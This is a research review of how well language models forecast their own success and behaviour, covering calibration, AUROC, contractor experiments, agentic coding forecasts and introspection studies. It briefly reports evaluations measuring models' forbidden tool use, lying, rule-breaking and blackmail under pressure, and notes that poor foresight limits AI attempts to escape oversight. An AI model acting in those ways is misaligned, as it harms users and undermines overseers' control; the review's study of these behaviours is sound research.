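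A model's forecasts can be wrong about how often it succeeds, which tasks it will succeed at, or both. Suppose a model fails half its tasks, and it forecasts a 95% chance of success on every task it goes on to solve and 85% on every task it goes on to fail. Its average forecast is 90%, so it is *overconfident* by 40 percentage points. Yet its *discrimination* is perfect, because the solved tasks all have higher forecasts than the failed ones. Another model also fails half its tasks but forecasts 50% every time. This model is well *calibrated*, meaning that its forecasts match how often it succeeds, but they don't help anyone decide which tasks to give it.

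The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen solved task a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for the overconfident model above and 0.5, the same as random guessing, for the model that always states 50%. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so subtracting 40 percentage points from every forecast would correct the overconfident model's average and leave its AUROC at 1.

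*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early study of the subject, distinguished two probabilities, as Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues explain in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). P(True) is the probability that an answer the model has already produced is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model knows the answer, judged before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor of P(IK) and found that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Later researchers have more often asked the model itself for a number.

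### Python tasks with a single attempt

Barkan and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families on the 1,140 Python problems in the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed the model each problem and asked it to estimate, without solving the problem, how likely it was to solve it correctly in a single attempt. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to write the program.

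Every model overestimated its success rate. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most models predicted better than chance which tasks they would succeed on. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, though AUROC seemed to rise with capability among them.

Overconfidence can fall without any improvement in self-knowledge. If a model's forecast is 80% for every task and its success rate rises from 40% to 60%, its overconfidence halves. This may explain part of the Claude trend, since Barkan and colleagues ordered the models by a capability score that included BigCodeBench results. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that gives every task the same forecast has an AUROC of 0.5 however good it becomes at programming.

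Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which human participants and four language models predicted how well they would do at trivia questions, forecasts of football games and Academy Awards, and a game like Pictionary. Both the people and the models tended to overestimate how well they would do. According to Barkan and colleagues, the models in that research distinguished the tasks they would succeed at from those they would fail about as well as people did or better, and about as well as models did on the coding tasks.

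### Contracts that charge for failure

An agent that can decline a task and is penalized for failure needs some information about its absolute chance of success. Barkan and colleagues put models in this position by casting them as software contractors. Each model was offered nine BigCodeBench problems in a row. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one, so accepting was worthwhile on average if the chance of success was above one half. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result. Everything that had happened so far stayed in its prompt.

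Barkan and colleagues drew the solvable half of the contracts from 271 problems that every tested model had solved, and the unsolvable half from 193 that every model had failed. Each model worked through 512 series of nine contracts, one for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable contracts (2<sup>9</sup> = 512). The later models GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got slightly different problems so that the same split held for them.

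The third row of this table is an invented example. The others follow from the rules.

| How the model chooses | Solvable contracts accepted | Unsolvable contracts accepted | Average profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Declines everything | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Has some foresight | 65% | 35% | $0.15 |
| Has perfect foresight | 100% | 0% | $0.50 |

GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts a little and accepted far fewer contracts. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half the time, the rate that perfect foresight would produce, and its profit rose. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 gained most from experience, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained overconfident. Their average forecasts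 on the ninth contract were still above 50%, although they had been failing half the time.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it accepted fewer contracts. Its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. The hypothetical model that states 95% before successes and 85% before failures would earn nothing if it took every contract it rated above 50%, because it would accept them all. With the same forecasts, it would earn the maximum if it took only contracts it rated above 90%.

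The choice of problems probably made discrimination easier. A general sense of what language models find hard would be enough to separate a problem that every model solves from one that every model fails, since these differ more in difficulty than two problems near the limit of a single model's ability. Many models may have only this general sense. *LLM Metacognition*, a research post from the company Pareto, reports that the confidence of 19 frontier models followed a shared idea of difficulty and was only weakly related to how well each model did.

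The contractors also received accurate feedback, which users often don't give. *LADDER* (2026) is a benchmark for this harder case. It gives models a record of interactions with imperfect feedback, has them estimate their accuracy in different domains, and compares the estimates with their actual results.

Barkan and colleagues think that poor foresight currently limits several risks from misaligned AI, because a system that tried to gain resources or escape oversight would need to know which attempts would fail. They add that calibration could improve quickly in future models.

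### Sensible decisions based on inflated forecasts

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities they stated, but did badly because those probabilities were too high. To test this, they looked for a threshold of stated probability above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. The threshold could vary with the model's profit so far, which ranged from −$8 to $8. The best-fitting thresholds matched nearly all of the models' decisions.

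They then used the thresholds to work out how much each model valued money. Let *u*(*w*) be the value of having *w* dollars, and let *p* be the threshold at that point. A model whose forecast is exactly *p* should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

The scale is arbitrary, so we can set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. If the threshold is always 0.6, the equation gives *u*(−1) = −1.5 and *u*(2) ≈ 1.67. Losing a dollar then matters one and a half times as much as gaining one, and a second dollar is worth about two thirds as much as the first. By this measure, all the models were *risk-averse*. Their risk aversion explains how a modest fall in Sonnet 3.5's forecasts could greatly reduce the number of contracts it accepted.

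Part of this test cannot fail. Barkan and colleagues note that every model valued more money above less, as a rational agent should. But the equation can be rearranged to

*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*) = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) · (*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)),

so whenever the thresholds lie between 0 and 1, each extra dollar has a positive value. The evidence for rationality therefore comes from how well the thresholds fit, and even this is weak for a model that accepts almost everything, because a low threshold will fit its decisions whatever its forecasts are.

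The format of the replies also matters, because the model wrote its probability immediately before its decision. Barkan and colleagues take the close match between the two as a sign that stated confidence reflects whatever guides the models' decisions. But a model could also produce a number with little basis and then choose the decision that fits it. And if a model stated an 80% chance of success but decided as if it were 60%, it would look risk-averse by this method even if it valued every dollar equally.

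### Forecasts during a long task

Barkan and colleagues also tested models on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported problem in existing code. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a Python script. It estimated its chance of solving the task after each call and once more after submitting its work.

For most of the ten models, forecasts did not improve as the agents got to know each task, although the researchers had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked. Only GPT-4o, which performed worst on the tasks, became much less overconfident.

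The Sonnet models' AUROC rose during the early steps and then dropped below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, but it eventually caught up on the latter. Several of them were again much better at telling the two kinds of task apart when asked to reflect on the work they had submitted. Most of the OpenAI models improved step by step, and the final AUROC was significantly higher than the first for GPT-4o, GPT 4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 with reasoning switched off. Models that reasoned at length before answering forecast no better than the others.

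*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require larger code changes. An agent did each task, and other copies of the same model forecast its result at different points. The forecasting copies could read the code but not run or change it.

| When the forecast was made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
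|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% (AUROC 0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After seeing the finished change | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After seeing it and looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

Before the attempt, even the best calibrated of these forecasts was twice the actual success rate. The models were also poor at predicting beforehand which tasks they would solve. With only 100 tasks, the 95% interval for AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.49 to 0.78 for Opus 4.5, so neither is clearly better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish the tasks it would solve from those it would fail.

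These newer results are not directly comparable with the older ones, because the tasks are harder. Claude models had been getting better at forecasting their success on short Python problems, but their forecasts on long tasks were still inaccurate as of Opus 4.5. More capable models have since replaced all three, but greater capability alone may not improve forecasts much. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared frontier models with smaller ones on four evaluations, including one of capability, and found that the frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better at predicting their behaviour.

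In all three models, forecasts made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than forecasts made after the work was finished. The differences are not statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent had to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. The model's forecast before the attempt was 45%, with the explanation that the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to find. The forecast rose to 82% after the model saw the finished change, which looked tidy but did not work.

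The two studies found opposite changes in confidence midway through a task. Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, but confidence in Opus 4.5's attempts fell in 97% of cases. The difference may come from who made the forecast. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the agent judged its own progress, while in the newer one, a separate copy reviewed the work so far and was prompted to look for signs of confusion. The drop in the copy's confidence was little help in predicting failure, because it was similar on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed.

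Kaddour and colleagues tried taking the higher of the forecasts made before and after the work. This raised GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC to 0.68, but it also raised the model's overconfidence to 44 points. Picking the higher of two uncertain estimates raises the average, as in the optimizer's curse.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

An agent can recognise a difficult task without being able to tell that its current attempt is going wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates the two abilities by having agents try the same tasks several times. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and the tasks came from ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents act through text.

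In the first few steps, the AUROC of the agents' confidence was about 0.83 when comparing different tasks. When comparing attempts at the same task, it fell to 0.61 for the smaller agent and 0.46 for the larger one. Low figures are unavoidable at the first step, because every attempt at a task starts from the same information. But the agents did little better later on. Over all steps, their AUROC within a task was 0.65, while a rule that ranked earlier steps above later ones scored 0.75 and 0.68. That rule uses no information about the agent, and presumably works because failing attempts tend to run longer.

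A model can therefore achieve a high AUROC over a varied set of tasks just by recognising which tasks are hard. That is enough for choosing what to attempt, but an agent that must decide when to give up or ask for help also needs to notice when an attempt is failing.

### Rating one's skill at a kind of task

People often want to know whether a model is suitable for a whole job before they give it any particular case. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, asked four models how well they would do on 31 prediction problems, such as using a flight's schedule to predict whether it would be delayed. Each model was given a description of the data and the target, then rated its likely performance on scales from 1 to 5 and from 0 to 1, and also predicted its score directly. The score was again an area under the curve,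 which in the flight problem measured how well the model separated delayed flights from punctual ones.

GPT-4o's self-ratings were somewhat related to its results, but those of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were essentially unrelated to theirs. Ren and colleagues found a better guide by having a model make its predictions and measuring how widely these varied from case to case, which required no self-rating. This spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance across the problems and 27% in Llama's. A model that gives almost every flight the same chance of delay, for example, has probably found little in the data that helps it predict delays.

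Their results also suggest that general claims about expertise would be of little use. When they had GPT-4o-mini predict other columns of the same tables, only 19% of the variation in its performance was between tables, and the rest was between different predictions from the same table. Knowing that a model does well with airline data would therefore be little help in predicting how it will do on the next question about airlines.

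In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models for a yes or no on individual questions. Their "knowledge boundary" task contains 453 difficult questions from two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. A model answers each question and, in a separate conversation, is asked whether it thinks it can answer that question correctly. It scores a point for a yes if its answer was right, or for a no if its answer was wrong.

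On the 15 of these questions that Li and colleagues also gave to people, models' scores ranged from 29% for Claude 3 Haiku to 61% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 63% for o4-mini. Twelve of the 18 models scored below 50%, which is what choosing yes or no at random would score on average. Li and colleagues list a lower chance score, 20.2%, for the full task. Overconfidence would produce scores below 50%, because a model that always predicts it will succeed gets a score equal to its accuracy, which is low on questions this hard.

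Engineers, doctoral students and high-school students all scored much higher on self-awareness than the median model. The lowest-scoring group was 50.6% above it. But the scoring favours people who can answer almost none of the questions. A student who predicts failure on every question and gets every answer wrong scores 100%, whereas a model that can answer half of the questions must correctly predict which half to get the same score.

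### Models that claim too little

Underconfidence also occurs in these experiments, but less often than overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues found that 62% of forecasts on failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success, while 11% of forecasts on successful tasks gave less than a 30% chance. The clearest case of underconfidence is Opus 4.5 three quarters of the way through a task, when its average forecast was 17% and its actual success rate was 27%.

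A model can also turn down work it could do while still overestimating its chances of success. When Sonnet 3.5 accepted half of its contracts, and half were solvable, it declined as many solvable contracts as it accepted unsolvable ones. Someone who saw only its refusals would have thought it underconfident, but its average forecast was still above 50%.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know…* similarly distinguishes these two levels. Its early results indicate that recent frontier models can judge how confident they are in their knowledge and act on it, but they differ in how much confidence they require before acting, so some behave overconfidently and others underconfidently. The results also depend on whether a question tests facts or reasoning and whether it is multiple choice.

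Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident also depends on how hard its tasks are. A model that gives itself a 70% chance of success before every task is overconfident by 35 points if it succeeds at 35% of them and underconfident by 20 points if it succeeds at 90%. Researchers usually choose hard tasks because easy ones would leave too few failures to study, so they are more likely to find overconfidence.

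### Training models to hand tasks over

A model's statements should become more accurate if its training rewards accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested this on six small open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Before attempting each question, the model chose whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system.

These choices were scored with macro F1, which measures how well a model identifies the questions it can and can't solve, giving both groups equal weight. On mathematics, the four untrained Qwen3 models scored between 0.49 and 0.53. A model that can solve 80% of the questions and never delegates would score about 0.44, so these models did little better than attempting everything. The two OLMo2 models started higher, at 0.67 and 0.74.

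Reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one raised the Qwen3 scores to between 0.75 and 0.80 and the OLMo2 scores to 0.89. The gains were smaller in science. The models kept their ability to solve problems, and the improvement carried over to some subjects and datasets they had not trained on.

Yang and colleagues recorded which questions each model could solve before training, then trained it to reproduce those labels directly. On average, the trained models kept only about a third of their ability in mathematics and a fifth in science. In the case the researchers followed most closely, a model with 4 billion parameters, the labels it produced matched the original ones better and better while it became less and less able to solve the problems.

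The same model also shows why a correct overall rate is not enough. After learning from explanations written by a stronger model, it chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its choices about whether to attempt a question were correct, so it would have done slightly better by attempting them all. The version trained by reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

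### Wording, reasoning and tools

Every figure in these experiments depends on how the researchers worded the question. Barkan and colleagues' prompts all encouraged caution. The prompt for the Python problems included a warning that a wrong forecast could lead to "a very costly mistake", and the contractors' prompt described an earlier failure as a sign of overconfidence. The models were still overconfident, but the experiments had no version without the warnings, so we can't tell how much difference the warnings made.

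Kaddour and colleagues compared asking a model whether the finished work was correct with asking it to find bugs. The bug-finding prompt reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered forecasts by almost the same amount on successes and failures, so it did not help distinguish them. A standard statistical correction to the ordinary forecasts reduced the average calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. For Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, forecasts fell more on failures than on successes, which suggests that the search for bugs turned up some evidence, though these differences were not statistically significant.

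A model that can reason privately before replying may solve a short problem first and then report its confidence in the solution, which is closer to P(True) than to P(IK). Barkan and colleagues therefore switched reasoning off for the Python problems and contracts. Their results on these tasks are genuine forecasts, but they describe the models only with reasoning off. Li and colleagues left reasoning on, so some of their models may have worked out an answer before saying whether they could. Long agentic tasks avoid this problem because an agent can't complete them through private reasoning alone.

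The highest AUROC a model can reach also depends on the tasks. If a model has exactly a 50% chance of success at every task and predicts 50% each time, no better forecast is possible, but its AUROC is 0.5. A low AUROC can therefore mean either that a model lacks self-knowledge or that chance decides most of its results.

Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as being able to do a task. Yang and colleagues gave each model five attempts at a question. In mathematics, they counted a model as able to solve the question if it got one attempt right. In science, where a model could guess from a list of options, they required three. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has an 83% chance of getting at least one right out of five, but only a 16% chance of getting three or more. It would usually count as able under the first rule and unable under the second, so its answer about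 whether it can solve the question should depend on which rule is used.

Tools matter in the same way. An agent that can run its program and read the error messages may finish a task it would fail if it had to write the whole program at once. Barkan and colleagues told their agents how many tool calls they could make, and told the models in the Python experiment that they had one attempt. A model asked only "Can you do this?" has to guess which tools and how many attempts it would have.

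## Whether a model's self-predictions are about itself

Suppose a language model solves 60 out of 100 tasks. A second model solves 50 of those 60 and 10 of the others, so the two models get the same result on 80 tasks. Someone could therefore predict the first model's results with 80% accuracy using only the second model's results. If the first model predicts its own results with 80% accuracy, its predictions may reflect only which tasks are hard for language models in general, rather than anything specific to itself.

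*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains *privileged access* using the example of hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say. Similarly, a language model might have information about whether it has memorised a fact, which nobody could get from reading the question.

Researchers have looked for privileged access to both dispositions and capabilities. A *disposition* is what a model would do, such as give in when a user disputes a correct answer, and a *capability* is what it could do, such as answer a chemistry question correctly. Most of the experiments are about dispositions.

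### Controls for privileged access

| Control | Result expected from privileged access | Other possible causes of that result |
|---|---|---|
| Another model predicts the same behaviour from the same evidence | The model predicts itself better than the other model does | The model is a better predictor in general, or the other model is too unlike it |
| The model answers the same question about AI systems in general | Its answers about itself are more accurate | Asking about "you" changes how it answers |
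| Researchers change the model and ask again | Its answers change to match | The training taught it a description along with the behaviour |

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that look like introspection. Comparing two models can also hide a model's privileged access to itself if the outside model is much stronger.

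### Predictions by a second model

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as a reply's second word. They trained a second model to make the same predictions, using the first model's actual behaviour. In experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. This is evidence about dispositions on simple tasks. Binder and colleagues did not have the same success on more complex tasks or on tasks unlike those in training.

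The advantage also depended on fine-tuning. In the online discussion *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one of the researchers wrote that without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour worse than Llama-70B did, and GPT-4 predicted itself only slightly better than other models could.

A model's advantage in predicting itself may come from resemblance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work in which models were better at predicting other models that resembled them. A model resembles itself most of all, and the researchers found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this resemblance would produce. A model could then predict its own reply by working out what it would say, without knowing anything about itself as a particular system.

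Later tests have mostly failed to find privileged access. One concerned temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model had seemed able to report its own temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which four models judged the temperature behind their own sentences and one another's. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models'. Their reports tracked the style of the text, which any reader can see.

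In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. One change added a misleading sentence to a simple arithmetic problem. GPT-5.5 then gave 622 instead of the correct 623 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked separately, both said the edit would not change their answer. Reinforcement learning improved such predictions in three open models, but the trained models had no consistent advantage over other models in predicting themselves. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed an advantage on one task, but Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B: a model trained on the other's record matched the other's own predictions.

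*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the main recent result in favour. It compares explanations of a model's behaviour by how much they help someone predict that behaviour. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones. Access to its own reasoning might explain some of a model's advantage, but Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, had the advantage too. The other explanations came from different model families, so resemblance could again account for part of the difference.

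### *Strangers to Themselves*

*Strangers to Themselves*, published by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar in September 2026, uses nine evaluations and several controls at once. Eight of the evaluations measure dispositions:

- demographic bias in decisions such as whether to grant a loan;
- use of forbidden tools under pressure;
- giving up a correct answer when a user disputes it;
- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points;
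- breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer;
- handing that customer over to a human;
- lying under pressure;
- harmful acts, such as blackmail, when something threatens an AI agent's goals.

The ninth, called Capability, measures accuracy on exam questions in 57 subjects, with 20 questions per subject.

The researchers tested six small and medium-sized models, and three frontier models with and without reasoning. Each model predicted how its rate of success or misbehaviour would vary, for example from one exam subject to another. The researchers then correlated these predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions and results rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

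| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, given only a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general, given only a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model, asked about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general, shown the exact test items | 0.28 | 0.40 |
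| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, with the exact test items | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results, averaged | 0.53 | 0.83 |

When the test items were visible, answers to a question about AI agents in general predicted a model's behaviour about as well as answers to a question about the model itself. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.10 in favour of the general question to 0.03 in favour of the question about the model.

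The average of other models' self-predictions did even better, but this comparison is slightly unfair because averaging forecasts removes some of their individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar also compared single models. Each model's answers about itself predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.27 respectively.

Records of past behaviour improved predictions, but models gained no special benefit from the records being their own. Models shown some of their own measured rates predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28.

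The word "you" did shift the predicted rates. On harmful behaviours, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On Capability, where a high rate is flattering, they predicted a rate 7 points higher for themselves. They still underestimated their own accuracy by 8 points when they saw only a description, and overestimated it by 7 points when they saw the questions.

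A test can only find self-knowledge if models differ from one another. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it with the formula

1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's results and the average of the other models' results, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* were 0.6 and *c* were 0.9, the model-specific share would be about 0.56. The estimates run from about 0.04 for Capability to about 0.97 for rule-breaking in the airline task. The models largely agreed on which exam subjects were hard, so a model could have known very little about its own strengths that was not also true of the others. The failure to find self-knowledge therefore says more about dispositions than about capabilities.

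One side experiment suggests how a model can use information from its own processing without knowing that the information is about itself. Models read exam questions and predicted how a *named* model would score. Their predictions correlated at 0.21 with the named model's results but at 0.28 with their own. Reading a question seems to make a model start answering it, and the outcome seems to influence the prediction, whichever model the prediction is about. The apparent advantage in self-prediction on Capability mostly disappeared in the final test data.

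### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict their bias towards answering "yes", measured by how much more often they admitted to a behaviour when admitting it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". On new categories of question, the correlation between predictions and behaviour rose from 0.76 to about 0.95 for Gemma-4-31B and from −0.17 to about 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

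But fine-tuning also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict, so a tuned model could partly be describing how it behaved before tuning. Self-reports about demographic bias improved, but those about Capability and giving in to users did not improve consistently. The improvement on bias came partly from the tuned models behaving more like other models, which made them easier for anyone to predict.

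Another set of fine-tuned models learned to predict single replies, as in *Looking Inward*. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at this rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the average correlation of its broader self-reports barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a network computes what it needs for a particular reply when it reads the prompt, so training can teach it to report that, but no single prompt makes it compute how often it behaves in some way across many situations. If the hypothesis also holds for capabilities, a model might learn to judge whether it can answer a given chemistry question without learning how good it is at chemistry.

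### From what a model would do to what it could do

A model can predict whether it will give in to a user by anticipating its own reply, but to predict whether it will answer correctly, it must also judge whether that reply is right. Even a model that knew exactly what it would answer might not know which of its answers were wrong. If models predict their own dispositions poorly, that is a reason to doubt that they have general access to facts about themselves, but whether they can predict their own capabilities must be tested separately.

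Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on exam questions. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged both models more accurately than Llama did, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. When the predictors saw only the questions, they did about equally well. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

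Those two figures are weak evidence on their own, because Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly and a forecaster that always predicted success would have done about as well. A more informative result comes from Qwen3-8B, a small model that learned from the records of eight models, with access to their answers. Its forecasts for Llama3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 when it learned from Llama3.1-8B's record alone. Data about other models improved the forecasts, as one would expect if the models share many difficulties.

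Privileged access can also be hard to detect when models find the same tasks difficult. In the example of the 100 tasks, an outside observer can do well on the 80 where the models agree, so any advantage from self-knowledge has to appear on the other 20. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made this comparison with classifiers that read a network's internal activity while it processed a question. Their three models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On the full test sets, a model's own activity generally predicted its success no better than the best alternative from another model. Where the models disagreed, its own activity was better by about 5% on factual questions but had no advantage on mathematical ones.

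Selecting those questions puts the observer at a disadvantage, since its own result is always the opposite of the one it has to predict. But this only matters if the observer's activity reflects its own chances of success, which would be a kind of private information. The difference between subjects also makes sense, because whether a network has memorised a fact depends on its training, while much of what makes a mathematical problem hard is visible in the problem.

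Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn when trained to forecast their own accuracy. They gave ten open models multiple-choice questions and recorded each model's probability for every option. *Accuracy* was the probability on the correct option. *Consistency* measured how concentrated the probabilities were, from 0 when all options were equally likely to 1 when one option had all the probability. It was calculated as 1 − *H*/log *M*, where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities and *M* is the number of options.

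| Probabilities on four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the correct option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, a readout from the network reached a correlation of 0.73. The forecasts followed accuracy on questions similar to the training questions, but on less familiar ones they followed consistency more closely, so they were too high when a model firmly preferred a wrong answer.

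Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge because it is a property of the model's own state. Accuracy on familiar topics is closer to third-person knowledge, because an outside observer could learn it from the same record. In their experiments, only consistency carried over to new subjects, but it cannot be used to detect confident mistakes. They did not test whether one model could predict another's accuracy, so some of the consistency signal may be common to many models.

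### Predicting difficulty and noticing ignorance

Other experiments measure self-prediction without testing for privileged access. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tests whether models can predict their own replies on three tasks, two of them about dispositions. In one, models predicted which candidate words they would list as associations with a given word. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time, but always answering "no" would have scored above 50%, because most of the candidate words did not appear in the models' lists. In the other, models predicted whether they would refuse a request. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time, and nearly all the models tended to predict refusals and then answer.

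The third task came closer to testing whether models know their own capability. Models ranked four exam questions by how hard they would find them, from easiest to hardest. The true order put questions the model answered correctly before those it got wrong, and shorter answers before longer ones within each group. Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Models with reasoning ranked the questions no better than similar models without it, although they answered more of them correctly.

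That 70% partly reflects answer length rather than ability. The reasoning models answered 88.2% of the questions correctly. If their successes were independent, they would get both questions right in about 78% of pairs, and only answer length would determine the true order of those pairs. Ezra and colleagues also did not have another model predict the same rankings, so a general sense of question difficulty could explain the models' successful predictions.

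Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested whether models notice that they lack information. In a text-based game, players watch objects being put into containers, and players sometimes leave the room. A player may then have to name what is in a container. If the contents could have changed while the player was away, the player lacks know-how, since no answer is certain to be right. The player can ask a teammate who stayed, but loses half a point for asking. A correct answer earns one point.

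Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without writing out any reasoning, recent models matched people at recognising what a teammate knew, but no model did notably better than chance at recognising when it lacked the information itself. When they could write out their reasoning, several recent models also reached human level at recognising their own lack of information.

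The scoring allows another explanation. Asking guarantees a net half point, while the expected score for staying silent equals the probability that the contents have not changed. A player who thought the contents had probably stayed the same would do better by not asking. But when Ackerman put the question in words, with no points at stake, six models were right 95.0% of the time about the teammate's knowledge and 61.5% about their own. A similar group of models chose the right action in 91.9% of the self-knowledge cases when given a list of what each player knew, so they understood the rules.

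Anyone who reads the story can work out what the player has missed, so success in this game does not require privileged access. Ackerman shows that models can fail to draw a conclusion about themselves from public information even when they draw the same kind of conclusion about someone else.

### Changing the model and asking again

Some of the best evidence for self-knowledge comes from experiments that alter a model. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on particular behaviours, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models could then describe what they had learned, in statements such as "The code I write is insecure". Binder and colleagues found that after they changed a model's behaviour, it predicted the new behaviour.

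A model might give such a description because it is a common one for AI systems. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment that rules this out. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly chosen preferences, then asked the models in a separate conversation how much weight they gave each factor. The models could not infer the weights from common sense or from their earlier choices, yet their reports were informative. Reports from models without this training were unrelated to the weights. Still, training may have stored a fact about the preferences alongside the preferences, and a model could recall that fact without examining how it decides.

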